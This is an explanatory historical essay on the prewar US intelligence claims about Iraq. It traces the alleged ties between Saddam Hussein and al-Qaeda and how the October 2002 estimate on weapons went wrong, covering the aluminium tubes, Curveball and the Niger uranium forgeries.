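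President George W. Bush often linked Saddam Hussein with al-Qaeda. On 25 September 2002 he said that in the war on terror "you can't distinguish between al Qaeda and Saddam". In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 he asked Americans to "imagine those 19 hijackers with other weapons and other plans", armed this time by Saddam. Taken literally, that sentence describes a future attack, but it associates the actual hijackers with Saddam. On 1 May 2003 he said the invasion had "removed an ally of al Qaeda", but on 17 September he acknowledged that there was "no evidence" Saddam had been involved in the attacks. By then, many Americans believed he had been.

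### The Prague meeting

Dick Cheney came closest to alleging that Iraq took part in the attacks. On 9 December 2001 he told NBC it was "pretty well confirmed" that Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, had met an Iraqi intelligence official in Prague that April. The official was Ahmad al-Ani, who ran Iraq's intelligence station there. The claim came from the Czech intelligence service, which relied on a single informant.

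American analysts had doubts well before the war, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). In July 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, pointed out that the informant had recognised Atta only after newspapers and television had shown his face, about five months after the supposed meeting. The Czechs had been watching al-Ani, so it was odd that the informant had not reported the meeting in the spring. The CIA could confirm that Atta had visited Prague in 1994 and 2000 but found no record of a trip in 2001, and by January 2003 it was "increasingly skeptical" about the meeting.

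The FBI later found that Atta checked out of a hotel in Virginia Beach on 4 April 2001 and rented a flat in Florida on 11 April. His mobile phone was used to make several calls to Florida numbers between 6 and 17 April. Someone else could have made those calls, so they don't prove where he was, but nobody has found a ticket, border record or photograph that places him in Prague at the time. In June 2004 the staff of the 9/11 Commission wrote that "we do not believe that such a meeting occurred" (quoted in The Nation's *Al Qaeda Disconnect*). The Czech service stood by its informant until 2006.

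The CIA had one other lead. In January 2000, an Iraqi who worked as a greeter at Kuala Lumpur airport met another of the future hijackers there and shared a taxi with him. The greeter had got his job through an employee of the Iraqi embassy. After the greeter's capture in 2002, a foreign service working with the CIA reported that he had no connection to al-Qaeda or to Iraqi intelligence.

### Al-Libi and the training claim

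Bush's statement about poisons and gases depended largely on one prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA described as a senior al-Qaeda planner. Early in 2002 al-Libi told his interrogators that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons, starting in December 2000.

DIA analysts distrusted al-Libi's account as soon as they saw it. On 22 February 2002 they wrote that he could not say which Iraqis were involved, what materials they had used or where the training took place. They thought he was probably "intentionally misleading the debriefers" with stories that would hold their interest. They also considered Saddam unlikely to help a group he could not control.

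Over the next year US intelligence agencies stated the claim more firmly, though nobody had found new evidence for it. In July the DIA called the story "plausible" and no longer mentioned that al-Libi might be lying. CIA papers in June and September stated that Iraq had "provided" the training, although al-Libi was in no position to know whether the training had happened. In September George Tenet described the training to the Senate committee in a closed session and warned that the details were second-hand or came from sources of varying reliability. On 11 February 2003 he told the same committee in public, without that warning, that Iraq had "provided training in poisons and gases to two al-Qa'ida associates".

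Al-Libi withdrew the story in January 2004. He told CIA officers that he had started inventing things in American custody, after an interrogator threatened to hand him to another country's service. The Americans then handed him over, reportedly to Egypt. By his account, the interrogators there asked about al-Qaeda's connections with Iraq, a subject he knew nothing about. They shut him in a box roughly 50 centimetres square for about 17 hours, then punched him for 15 minutes. He then told them that three al-Qaeda members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons, using the names of real people so he could remember the details. They gave him food. When they moved on to biological weapons, he could not make up a story because he did not understand the term.

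The foreign service denied pressuring him, and the CIA said it could not tell which of his statements were true. Because he admitted to lying under duress, his retraction is also hard to trust. But the training claim is unsupported whether or not one believes the retraction. He gave no details that anyone could check, and neither the search of Iraq nor the questioning of other prisoners confirmed it.

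### Zarqawi in Iraq

The evidence about Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, was better, because he was in Iraq. He arrived in Baghdad under an alias in May 2002, possibly for medical treatment. Some of his associates were in the Kurdish northeast with Ansar al-Islam, an extremist group working on poisons. After the invasion, American investigators found cyanide salts at the group's site in the town of Sargat. On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq "harbors a deadly terrorist network" headed by Zarqawi.

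The intelligence did not establish that Saddam's regime harboured Zarqawi, in the sense of knowingly sheltering him. Saddam had not controlled the northeast since 1991. The case was stronger in Baghdad, because a foreign government had told the Iraqis that Zarqawi was there, and the CIA reasoned that such a thorough police state could surely find him. But the CIA wrote that it was uncertain how complicit the regime was.

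Captured files later showed that Iraqi intelligence had set up a special committee to catch Zarqawi but had failed. In 2005 the CIA concluded that the regime "did not have a relationship, harbor, or turn a blind eye toward" him. That conclusion fits less well with an episode from early 2003, when Iraqi officers arrested a man whom a foreign government suspected in the murder of an American diplomat in Jordan. The CIA attributed the killing to Zarqawi's network. An Iraqi official told the FBI that Saddam had ordered the man's release, and another former officer thought Saddam expected him to fight the Americans when they invaded.

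Bush was still using the example in June 2004, when a reporter asked him for the best evidence that Saddam had been in league with al-Qaeda. He replied, "Zarqawi is the best evidence." The Washington Times (2006) noted that he was still asserting a link in August 2006. Zarqawi did not swear allegiance to bin Laden until October 2004, when he was fighting the American occupation. According to a senior al-Qaeda prisoner, he had turned down several earlier approaches from bin Laden.

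### The briefings from Douglas Feith's office

The agencies' papers were more cautious than the speeches, and some senior officials wanted a different reading of the evidence. On 22 January 2002 Paul Wolfowitz asked Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The reply two days later described "few direct links", though it suggested "more robust indirect links". That spring a DIA analyst on loan to the office began reviewing old intelligence. She included raw reports, which are unassessed accounts from informants and foreign services. The agencies had left some of these out of their finished papers. In July Wolfowitz told the analyst, another officer on loan and his special assistant to write a critique of the agencies' work.

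The CIA's head of analysis had asked its analysts what they would conclude if they stretched their evidence "to the maximum". *Iraq and al-Qa'ida* (2002), the paper they completed that June, reported more than a decade of contacts but compared the two sides to rival intelligence services, each trying to exploit the other. One of Feith's staff responded that the CIA's interpretation "ought to be ignored". A DIA analyst who checked the 26 points in a July memo from Feith's office disagreed with more than half of them.

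The team briefed Donald Rumsfeld on 8 August and, at his direction, Tenet on 15 August. On 16 September they briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Cheney's chief of staff. In *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis*, Levin (2004) compared the versions of the briefing and found more than 35 differences. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, had voted against the war, but the most important differences are undisputed. The White House version included a slide, withheld from Tenet, on "fundamental problems" in the agencies' methods. It also listed the Prague meeting as a "known" contact, though the CIA could not confirm it at the time. The briefers concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a "mature symbiotic relationship". Tenet did not learn of the White House briefing until February 2004.

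On the slide about methods, Feith's staff argued that the agencies were demanding courtroom proof, that both sides would have hidden any relationship well, and that secular and religious enemies of the United States might still work together. They added that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is reasonable up to a point, since a secret alliance would leave few traces. But the agencies had not ruled out cooperation, and they had reports, some from al-Qaeda prisoners, that both leaders were wary of it. If good concealment can explain any lack of evidence, then failing to find evidence can never count against the alliance.

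Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, reported on the work of Feith's staff in February 2007, and his testimony appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). He found the work legal and authorised but "inappropriate", because the staff had not clearly shown senior officials where they disagreed with the intelligence agencies' consensus. He also found that the available intelligence did not fully support some of their conclusions. The Office of Special Plans, a unit under Feith that press accounts often blamed, had done none of this work.

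Feith called the finding "bizarre", according to Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence*. His old office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had already set out a defence in *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). It argued that Wolfowitz had ordered a critique rather than an intelligence assessment, that the staff had marked every version as a draft, and that nobody who heard the briefing could have mistaken it for the CIA's view. Christina Shelton, who gave part of the briefing to Tenet, denied his later claim that she had called the relationship "an open-and-shut case". In *Iraq, al-Qaeda and Tenet's Equivocation* (2007), she recalled saying that its secrecy made its full extent hard to know.

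Wolfowitz was entitled to ask for a second opinion, and outside questions can improve analysis, but that does not excuse describing the Prague meeting as a known fact. Feith's staff said they had left the critical slide out of Tenet's version to avoid distracting from the substance, yet Tenet was the person best placed to answer its criticism.

The briefings' effect is harder to judge. Levin argued that officials' public statements followed Feith's version more closely than the agencies'. He cited Cheney, who in January 2004 recommended a leaked summary by Feith as the "best source of information". However, the two main claims in the Cincinnati speech, the decade of contacts and the training in poisons, were in the CIA's own reporting, and Tenet repeated both to Congress.

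### What the contacts amounted to

Iraq and al-Qaeda did have contacts. Early in 1995 an Iraqi intelligence officer, Faruq Hijazi, met bin Laden in Sudan, with instructions from Saddam "only to listen". Bin Laden asked for an office in Iraq, Chinese sea mines, military training and broadcasts of sermons by a cleric hostile to the Saudi monarchy. Hijazi told American interrogators that Saddam refused everything except possibly the broadcasts. But an Iraqi document that the DIA considers authentic records that Saddam agreed to the broadcasts, and that Iraq would "leave the door open" to cooperation.

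The 9/11 Commission also cited reports that an Iraqi delegation visited Afghanistan in 1998 and that Iraqi officials offered bin Laden a safe haven in about 1999, which he declined. In its final report of July 2004, as quoted by The Washington Times (2004), the Commission said it had seen "no evidence" that the contacts "ever developed into a collaborative operational relationship". It had also seen no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda develop or carry out any attack on the United States.

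A month earlier the Commission's staff had written that the contacts did not appear to have produced a "collaborative relationship", without the word "operational". Defenders of the war took the later addition of that word as a retreat, for example in the Washington Examiner's *Yes, There Is a Connection* (2004). The new wording leaves more room for loose dealings between the two sides, but it does not support the claim that Iraq had a part in the attacks. *Bush Contradicted On Iraq & al Qaeda?* (2004) reported that commissioners disagreed about whether the staff had contradicted the administration. Their disagreement is easier to understand given the administration's vague language, since "ties" could mean a single conversation in Khartoum or a working alliance.

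In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the prewar assessments with captured documents and prisoners' statements. In January 2003 the CIA had counted at least eight direct meetings between Iraq and al-Qaeda reported by reliable sources, and several dozen reported by weaker ones. The committee could confirm only one, the meeting in Sudan. It also found that an al-Qaeda envoy had visited Baghdad in 1998 and 2002, and that Saddam had refused to see him both times. According to a former Iraqi official, the envoy had come in 1998 to ask for $10 million. The CIA had described Iraq and al-Qaeda as two parties exploiting each other. The committee concluded that this was right about bin Laden but wrong about Saddam, who had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for material or operational help.

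Once captured, Saddam and his officials had good reason to deny an alliance, and the committee acknowledged that it could not verify everything they said. The United States also never searched for terrorist links as thoroughly as for weapons. But the documents largely matched the prisoners' accounts, and the forged papers the committee knew of suggested a link between Iraq and Zarqawi. British intelligence reached much the same view in the CIG's *A Review of Intelligence on Possible Links* (2004), which judged that the contacts had never gone beyond the exploratory stage.

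### The argument from a small chance

Many defenders of the war applied the reasoning of Cheney's one per cent remark to the chance that Saddam would give WMD to terrorists, and did not rely on any past alliance. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who worked on Iraq in Clinton's White House, thinks the officials who asserted a link were sincere (*If not for 9/11, would the US have invaded Iraq?*, 2021). He writes that they underestimated what terrorists could do without a state behind them and assumed that shared enemies would lead to cooperation, so they were ready to believe even outlandish reports.

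This argument depends on how likely Saddam was to arm terrorists and how a war would change that, not on the Prague meeting or al-Libi's story. The agencies had addressed both questions by October 2002. A senior intelligence official told the Senate that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future if he did not feel threatened. In that month's estimate of Iraq's weapons, analysts wrote that he might take the "extreme step" of helping Islamist terrorists strike the United States if he was desperate and wanted a last chance at revenge. They had little confidence in predicting what he would do, but their reasoning implied that an invasion would increase the danger.

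In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available when they gave them. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee found several claims unsupported but only one that the intelligence contradicted, the suggestion that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists for attacks on the United States. In 2006 the committee had reported no sign that Iraq had considered using al-Qaeda against the United States, even as the invasion approached.

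## How the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons went wrong

In September 2002 Congress was preparing to debate a war over Iraq's weapons, but the American intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to those weapons. Their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000. Dick Cheney was already saying in public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones, as Kerr notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, not the White House, asked the agencies for an estimate.

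### Three weeks

Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet on 9 September to ask for an estimate, with an unclassified summary for the public. Bob Graham, Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin sent letters over the next eight days. Feinstein told Bush that Congress needed a formal assessment before it could decide on any resolution. At a hearing, Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, remarked that the president had no such estimate to go by, and Tenet replied that he saw the president six days a week.

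The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks. The official in charge told the Senate Intelligence Committee that estimates normally take months, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. The drafters took much of the text from papers the agencies had already published. Agency representatives then reviewed the draft in one long session, when they might normally have held several. A standing committee of nuclear experts repeatedly tried to meet about the most disputed evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes, but never did.

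Some of the hurry was avoidable. In July Graham had asked for an estimate on covert action that would also cover Iraq's weapons. The CIA's congressional office replied that covert action was not a proper subject for an estimate, and did not tell the officials responsible for weapons about the request. This account comes from the *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq. Bush appointed the commission in 2004 under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

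Many of the analysts told Senate staff that more time would have improved the wording without changing the conclusions. They are probably right, since they had held these views for months. But the wording mattered. A State Department analyst said the agencies had failed to make the summary match the more careful text behind it, and that many readers read only the summary.

### The judgments and the public version

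*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was produced by the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates. It ran to about 90 pages and opened with a few pages of "key judgments", which gave the main conclusions, the agencies' stated confidence in them, and the objections the agencies recorded.

| Judgment | Stated confidence | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|
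| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | None |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department's intelligence bureau. The Energy Department agreed about the programme but not about the tubes |
| Iraq is developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological agents | Not given | Air Force intelligence |
| In desperation, Saddam might share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda | Low | None |

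The agencies also thought Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year". They judged that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. They thought Iraq could build a nuclear bomb within a year if it obtained enough weapons-grade material from abroad.

The public received a different paper on 4 October. The White House had asked for an unclassified "white paper" on Iraq's weapons in May, when there was no classified estimate to summarise. The council's staff kept working on it separately after the senators' request and tried to make the two texts consistent only near the end. In the process they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments, so the classified summary stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts later told the Senate that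 a phrase such as "we judge" should have preceded that statement.

The white paper's readers got even fewer warnings. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that appeared only in the classified text. The public version omitted the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, as well as the State Department's dissent. Readers learned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

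The White House released excerpts from the classified estimate, including the dissents, on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion. Bush had allegedly already authorised Cheney's chief of staff to share similar information with a *New York Times* reporter, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006). When the Archive requested the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text (National Security Archive, 2004).

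### The aluminium tubes

To make fuel for a uranium bomb, a country has to separate the rare, lighter form of uranium from the common, heavier one. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so a bomb programme needs thousands, and their rotors must be strong enough not to fly apart at such speeds.

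In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. UN rules barred Iraq from importing them. A shipment seized in Jordan that summer gave American experts samples to test.

CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The alloy was strong enough for a rotor, and the Iraqis were demanding very precise dimensions and paying what looked like a high price. The size roughly matched two old centrifuge designs, one by Jesse Beams and one by Gernot Zippe. The analysts knew these designs were far from the best, but Iraq had built aluminium rotors before without much foreign help, and they reasoned that it would build what it could. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the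 government's authority on conventional weapons, also told them that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings.

The Energy Department's experts, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, disagreed. They argued that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. Before 1991, Iraq had used German help and carbon-fibre rotors to build a prototype that could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine made from these tubes. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce one bomb a year, and no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. Beams had never got his design beyond a pilot plant.

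They also had a better explanation for the tubes. Iraq already made an 81 mm artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa rocket. Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy for this rocket, and its tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including the wall thickness. The Energy Department published these details within the government in August 2001.

The Army centre's two main rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81 when they gave their opinion. The centre also did not know how exact the measurements had to be for the Medusa or similar American rockets. At least fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had used the same alloy in rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications to check the rocket theory, but in early September 2002 the agency rejected the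 idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA's other points were weak too. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, less than the $19.27 an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department for a less precise version. The tubes' measurements seemed too precise for a rocket, but they were less precise than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes before using them as centrifuge rotors, which would have wasted the precision. The Energy Department's explanation was that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need.

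The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes. In the first test, which the estimate cited, a tube reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. In January 2003, the contractors' first results from faster tests suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had mistaken equipment failures for tube failures, and the contractors supplied corrected figures showing that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department did not accept the correction.

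Both sides agreed that Iraq could have made centrifuges from the tubes. CIA officials stressed this agreement when they briefed policymakers, though it did not settle what the tubes were for. Iraq's conduct was also odd, because its rocket makers had accepted cruder tubes while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. Even the postwar investigators, who concluded that rockets were the best explanation, found this. An analyst in 2002 could reasonably have kept the centrifuge theory open, but the drafters went further, citing the tubes as part of "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

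The estimate recorded the Energy Department's objection in a single bracketed sentence in the key judgments. The objection was easy to misread, because the department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and rejected only the tubes as evidence. The department relied on attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the reassembly of nuclear scientists and reports of uranium from Africa. CIA and DIA analysts would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The two sides agreed for reasons that undercut each other, and a reader who saw only "most agencies" could not tell. An Energy Department analyst later admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the programme was not under way.

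### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had helped build laboratories on trucks, where Iraq made biological weapons out of inspectors' sight. He described a 1998 production run in which an accident killed twelve workers. American officials knew him by the codename Curveball.

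The BND questioned Curveball and gave summaries to the DIA's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him, saying that he refused to see Americans and spoke no English. The DIA service did not try to check him. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and believed that analysts vouched for a source by finding his reports credible. But analysts could only judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, not whether he had been where he claimed.

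Only one American official is known to have met Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA saw him for a medical check to find out whether he had been exposed to biological agents or vaccinated against them. The check was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.

Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though that service still believed much of his story. The CIA's weapons analysts saw all these warnings but kept their confidence in him because his descriptions were detailed and his design would work.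 They decided that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive satellites. Analysts outside the CIA did not receive the messages about his behaviour.

In late September or early October 2002, as the agencies were finishing the estimate, Tyler Drumheller, head of the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence officer over lunch for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the officer replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially. Drumheller said he passed this on but did not think it very important, because he assumed there were other sources.

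Besides Curveball, three sources had reported on mobile laboratories, with one report each. The first, another asylum seeker, withdrew his account after the war. The second had come from Ahmad Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and by July analysts were citing it again. That left one report, from a source whom a foreign service would not identify. The estimate's drafters attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources" and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". They meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

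On 19 December the deputy CIA director's executive assistant called a meeting to settle the question. One of Drumheller's subordinates argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, that his stories had improved over time and that he had become less helpful once he could stay in Germany. The CIA's biological weapons analyst answered that another source supported Curveball and that the subordinate did not know Curveball's reporting well enough. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and drafted a summary for the deputy director that gave five reasons to believe Curveball and played down the doubts.

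Drumheller said he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball and raised the matter again with Tenet by telephone on the night before Colin Powell's UN speech in February 2003. McLaughlin remembered no such warning. Tenet remembered the call but said they had not discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission could not settle who was right. It found that the criticism became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the agency, and it found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about it.

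The DIA had a chance to correct the other error. One of its officials knew about the fabrication notice and attended two meetings to vet Powell's speech. He did not object, because he did not realise that the information they were discussing came from the source covered by the notice. Powell used both men's claims in the speech.

Postwar interviews and travel records showed that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. He told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam. The CIA had thought that he mainly wanted asylum, and it found no sign that Chalabi's group had directed him.

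### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, Italian intelligence gave the CIA three reports about a deal between Iraq and Niger. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. Iraq already had about that much, which the IAEA checked every year, so a secret supply would have mattered mainly because Iraq could enrich it without the inspectors noticing.

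Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who had once served in Niger, to investigate. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no contract with Iraq. But he also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He had let the subject drop because of UN sanctions. Wilson's trip weakened the claim that Iraq had made a deal, but gave some support to the idea that it had been interested in one.

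The drafters kept the uranium claim out of the key judgments but wrote in the main text that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". They said they could not confirm whether it had obtained any. A CIA analyst later said that, with more time, he would have qualified the word "vigorously". The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims "highly dubious", but its comment appeared sixty pages later, in an annex on aluminium tubes. Only the Energy Department gave the reports much weight.

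On 9 October 2002, days after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist handed the American embassy in Rome the documents behind the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned the other agencies that they might not be authentic. CIA officers had received copies but did not keep them or send them to headquarters, because the embassy had already sent them to the State Department. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get them until several months later.

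Meanwhile the claim about African uranium kept circulating, even though Tenet had persuaded the White House in early October to cut it from Bush's Cincinnati speech. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked what evidence of a nuclear programme there was besides the tubes, and the CIA's weapons analysts cited the African reports without mentioning the doubts about the documents.

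In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said that, according to the British government, Saddam had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Britain had published the claim the previous September. Bush's sentence became known as the "sixteen words". CIA officials reviewed the address beforehand, and nobody from the intelligence agencies asked for the line to be removed.

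The IAEA recognized the papers as forgeries almost as soon as the Americans handed them over. Names and titles were wrong, the signatures were fake, and one document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency's director reported the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. The CIA recalled its three reports in April, and in July the White House conceded that the sentence should not have been in the speech. The British government has never withdrawn the claim. It maintained that it had separate intelligence about the 1999 visit, and a British review in 2004 called the claim "well-founded". Bush's sentence may therefore have been literally accurate about what Britain believed. But American officials had no reliable evidence of their own, and the speech to Congress left out the doubts that some of them had recorded.

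### Old assumptions and stacked judgments

The three mistakes had a common origin in the 1990s. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had thought. In 1995 they learned that it had also made far more biological agent than anyone had estimated. Analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons programs. They continued to believe this after the inspectors, their best source of information, left in December 1998.

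The intelligence agencies were careful at first. As late as December 2000 they wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. On biological weapons they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm any production. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The main new evidence in those two years was more reports from Curveball.

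The WMD Commission blames this partly on "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The clearest case is the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq had not accounted for all its old chemical weapons, so analysts assumed that it still had a stockpile. In satellite pictures they saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots and took them for decontamination vehicles, a sign that crews were moving chemical shells. If the army was moving chemical shells, they reasoned, Iraq had probably been making more. So they wrote that Iraq had added much of the stockpile "in the last year".

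Any of these steps could be wrong. Kerr notes that the trucks could equally have been there in case of fire. American satellites had also begun photographing some of these depots more often, and the analysts did not know by how much. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the extra photographs. As a hypothetical example, if each of three steps has a 70 per cent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three are right is about 34 per cent.

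Analysts also based judgments about one kind of weapon on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then they read Curveball's reports and reasoned that if Iraq was secretly making biological weapons, it was probably making chemical ones too. The reports raised the agencies' confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons, although Curveball, an engineer, had never claimed to know anything about them.

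Analysts also treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In one memo to a senior policymaker, CIA officials wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspectors, showed that the mobile units were "well hidden". They called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story", although it was true. The CIA's nuclear analysts later said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so an unsuccessful search was weaker evidence than it would have been in a more open country, but it was still some evidence that there was nothing to find.

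### Why three reports can be worth one, or none

The cost of relying on one source is easier to see with numbers. These are illustrative and do not come from any agency.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that Iraq has a secret weapons programme. A report arrives of a kind that is three times likelier if the programme exists than if it does not. The analyst should multiply the odds by three, which makes them 3 to 1. If two more such reports arrive from people who have no connection with the first or with each other, the sum is

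1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 96 per cent.

If all three reports come from one man, the second and third add nothing, because once he has told his story he will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. The odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If he is also a fabricator, he would have told the story whether or not there was a programme, so the analyst should multiply the starting odds by one, which leaves them even.

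Almost 100 reports came from Curveball. A thick file feels like strong evidence, even though analysts did not literally multiply by three for each report. They also could not easily tell how many people were behind the file, because CIA reports usually did not show whether several of them came from the same source. Allied services exchanged reports without naming their informants, so two governments could seem to confirm each other when both were relying on one person. The agreement among foreign services that Iraq had such weapons, which defenders of the estimate often mention, rested partly on shared sources of this kind.

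Most analysts in 2002 did not start at even odds. If they started at 9 to 1 because of Iraq's record, they would still have been at 90 per cent after discovering that Curveball was a liar. That may be why so many later said they could not see how they would have reached a different conclusion. They may have been right, but their confidence would then have rested mostly on what Iraq had done before 1991. If the agencies had presented the argument that way, Congress could have weighed it for itself.

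Failed searches should lower the odds that a weapons programme exists. If inspectors had a one in two chance of finding a real programme in each independent search, each failure should halve the odds that there was one. Analysts who explained every failure by concealment never lowered their odds.

### How the caveats disappeared

A determined reader could have found many of the doubts in the classified estimate. McLaughlin argued in 2004 that anyone who read all of it would have found "ample material for serious debate". But the agencies did not admit until page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, and by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. The estimate was also nearly twice as long as usual, which encouraged people to read only the summary and may have made them think there was more evidence than there was.

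The president and his senior advisers also received daily briefs made up of short articles, often with headlines more alarming than the text. Several articles on one subject could look like mounting evidence even when they all came from one informant. If a policymaker asked a question, the answer might come as another article, which other recipients would also see. The White House refused to give the briefs to the Senate, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission saw a limited selection.

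Analysts also knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case. That is a sensible way to decide whether soldiers need gas masks. But the analysts did not tell readers they were doing this, and Congress was using the same document to decide whether to send the soldiers.

### What the agencies got right

The WMD Commission told Bush in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. They were right, however, that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre range limit, and that Saddam had no nuclear weapon and not enough material to make one. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, correctly doubting that Iraq's new drone was mainly for spreading germs, since it was small and better suited to reconnaissance. A State Department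 analyst agreed but said he did not join the dissent because of the rush.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological ones. It suggests that political pressure partly explains why their assessments later changed. The two main American inquiries found no evidence of such pressure, although three Democratic senators disagreed.

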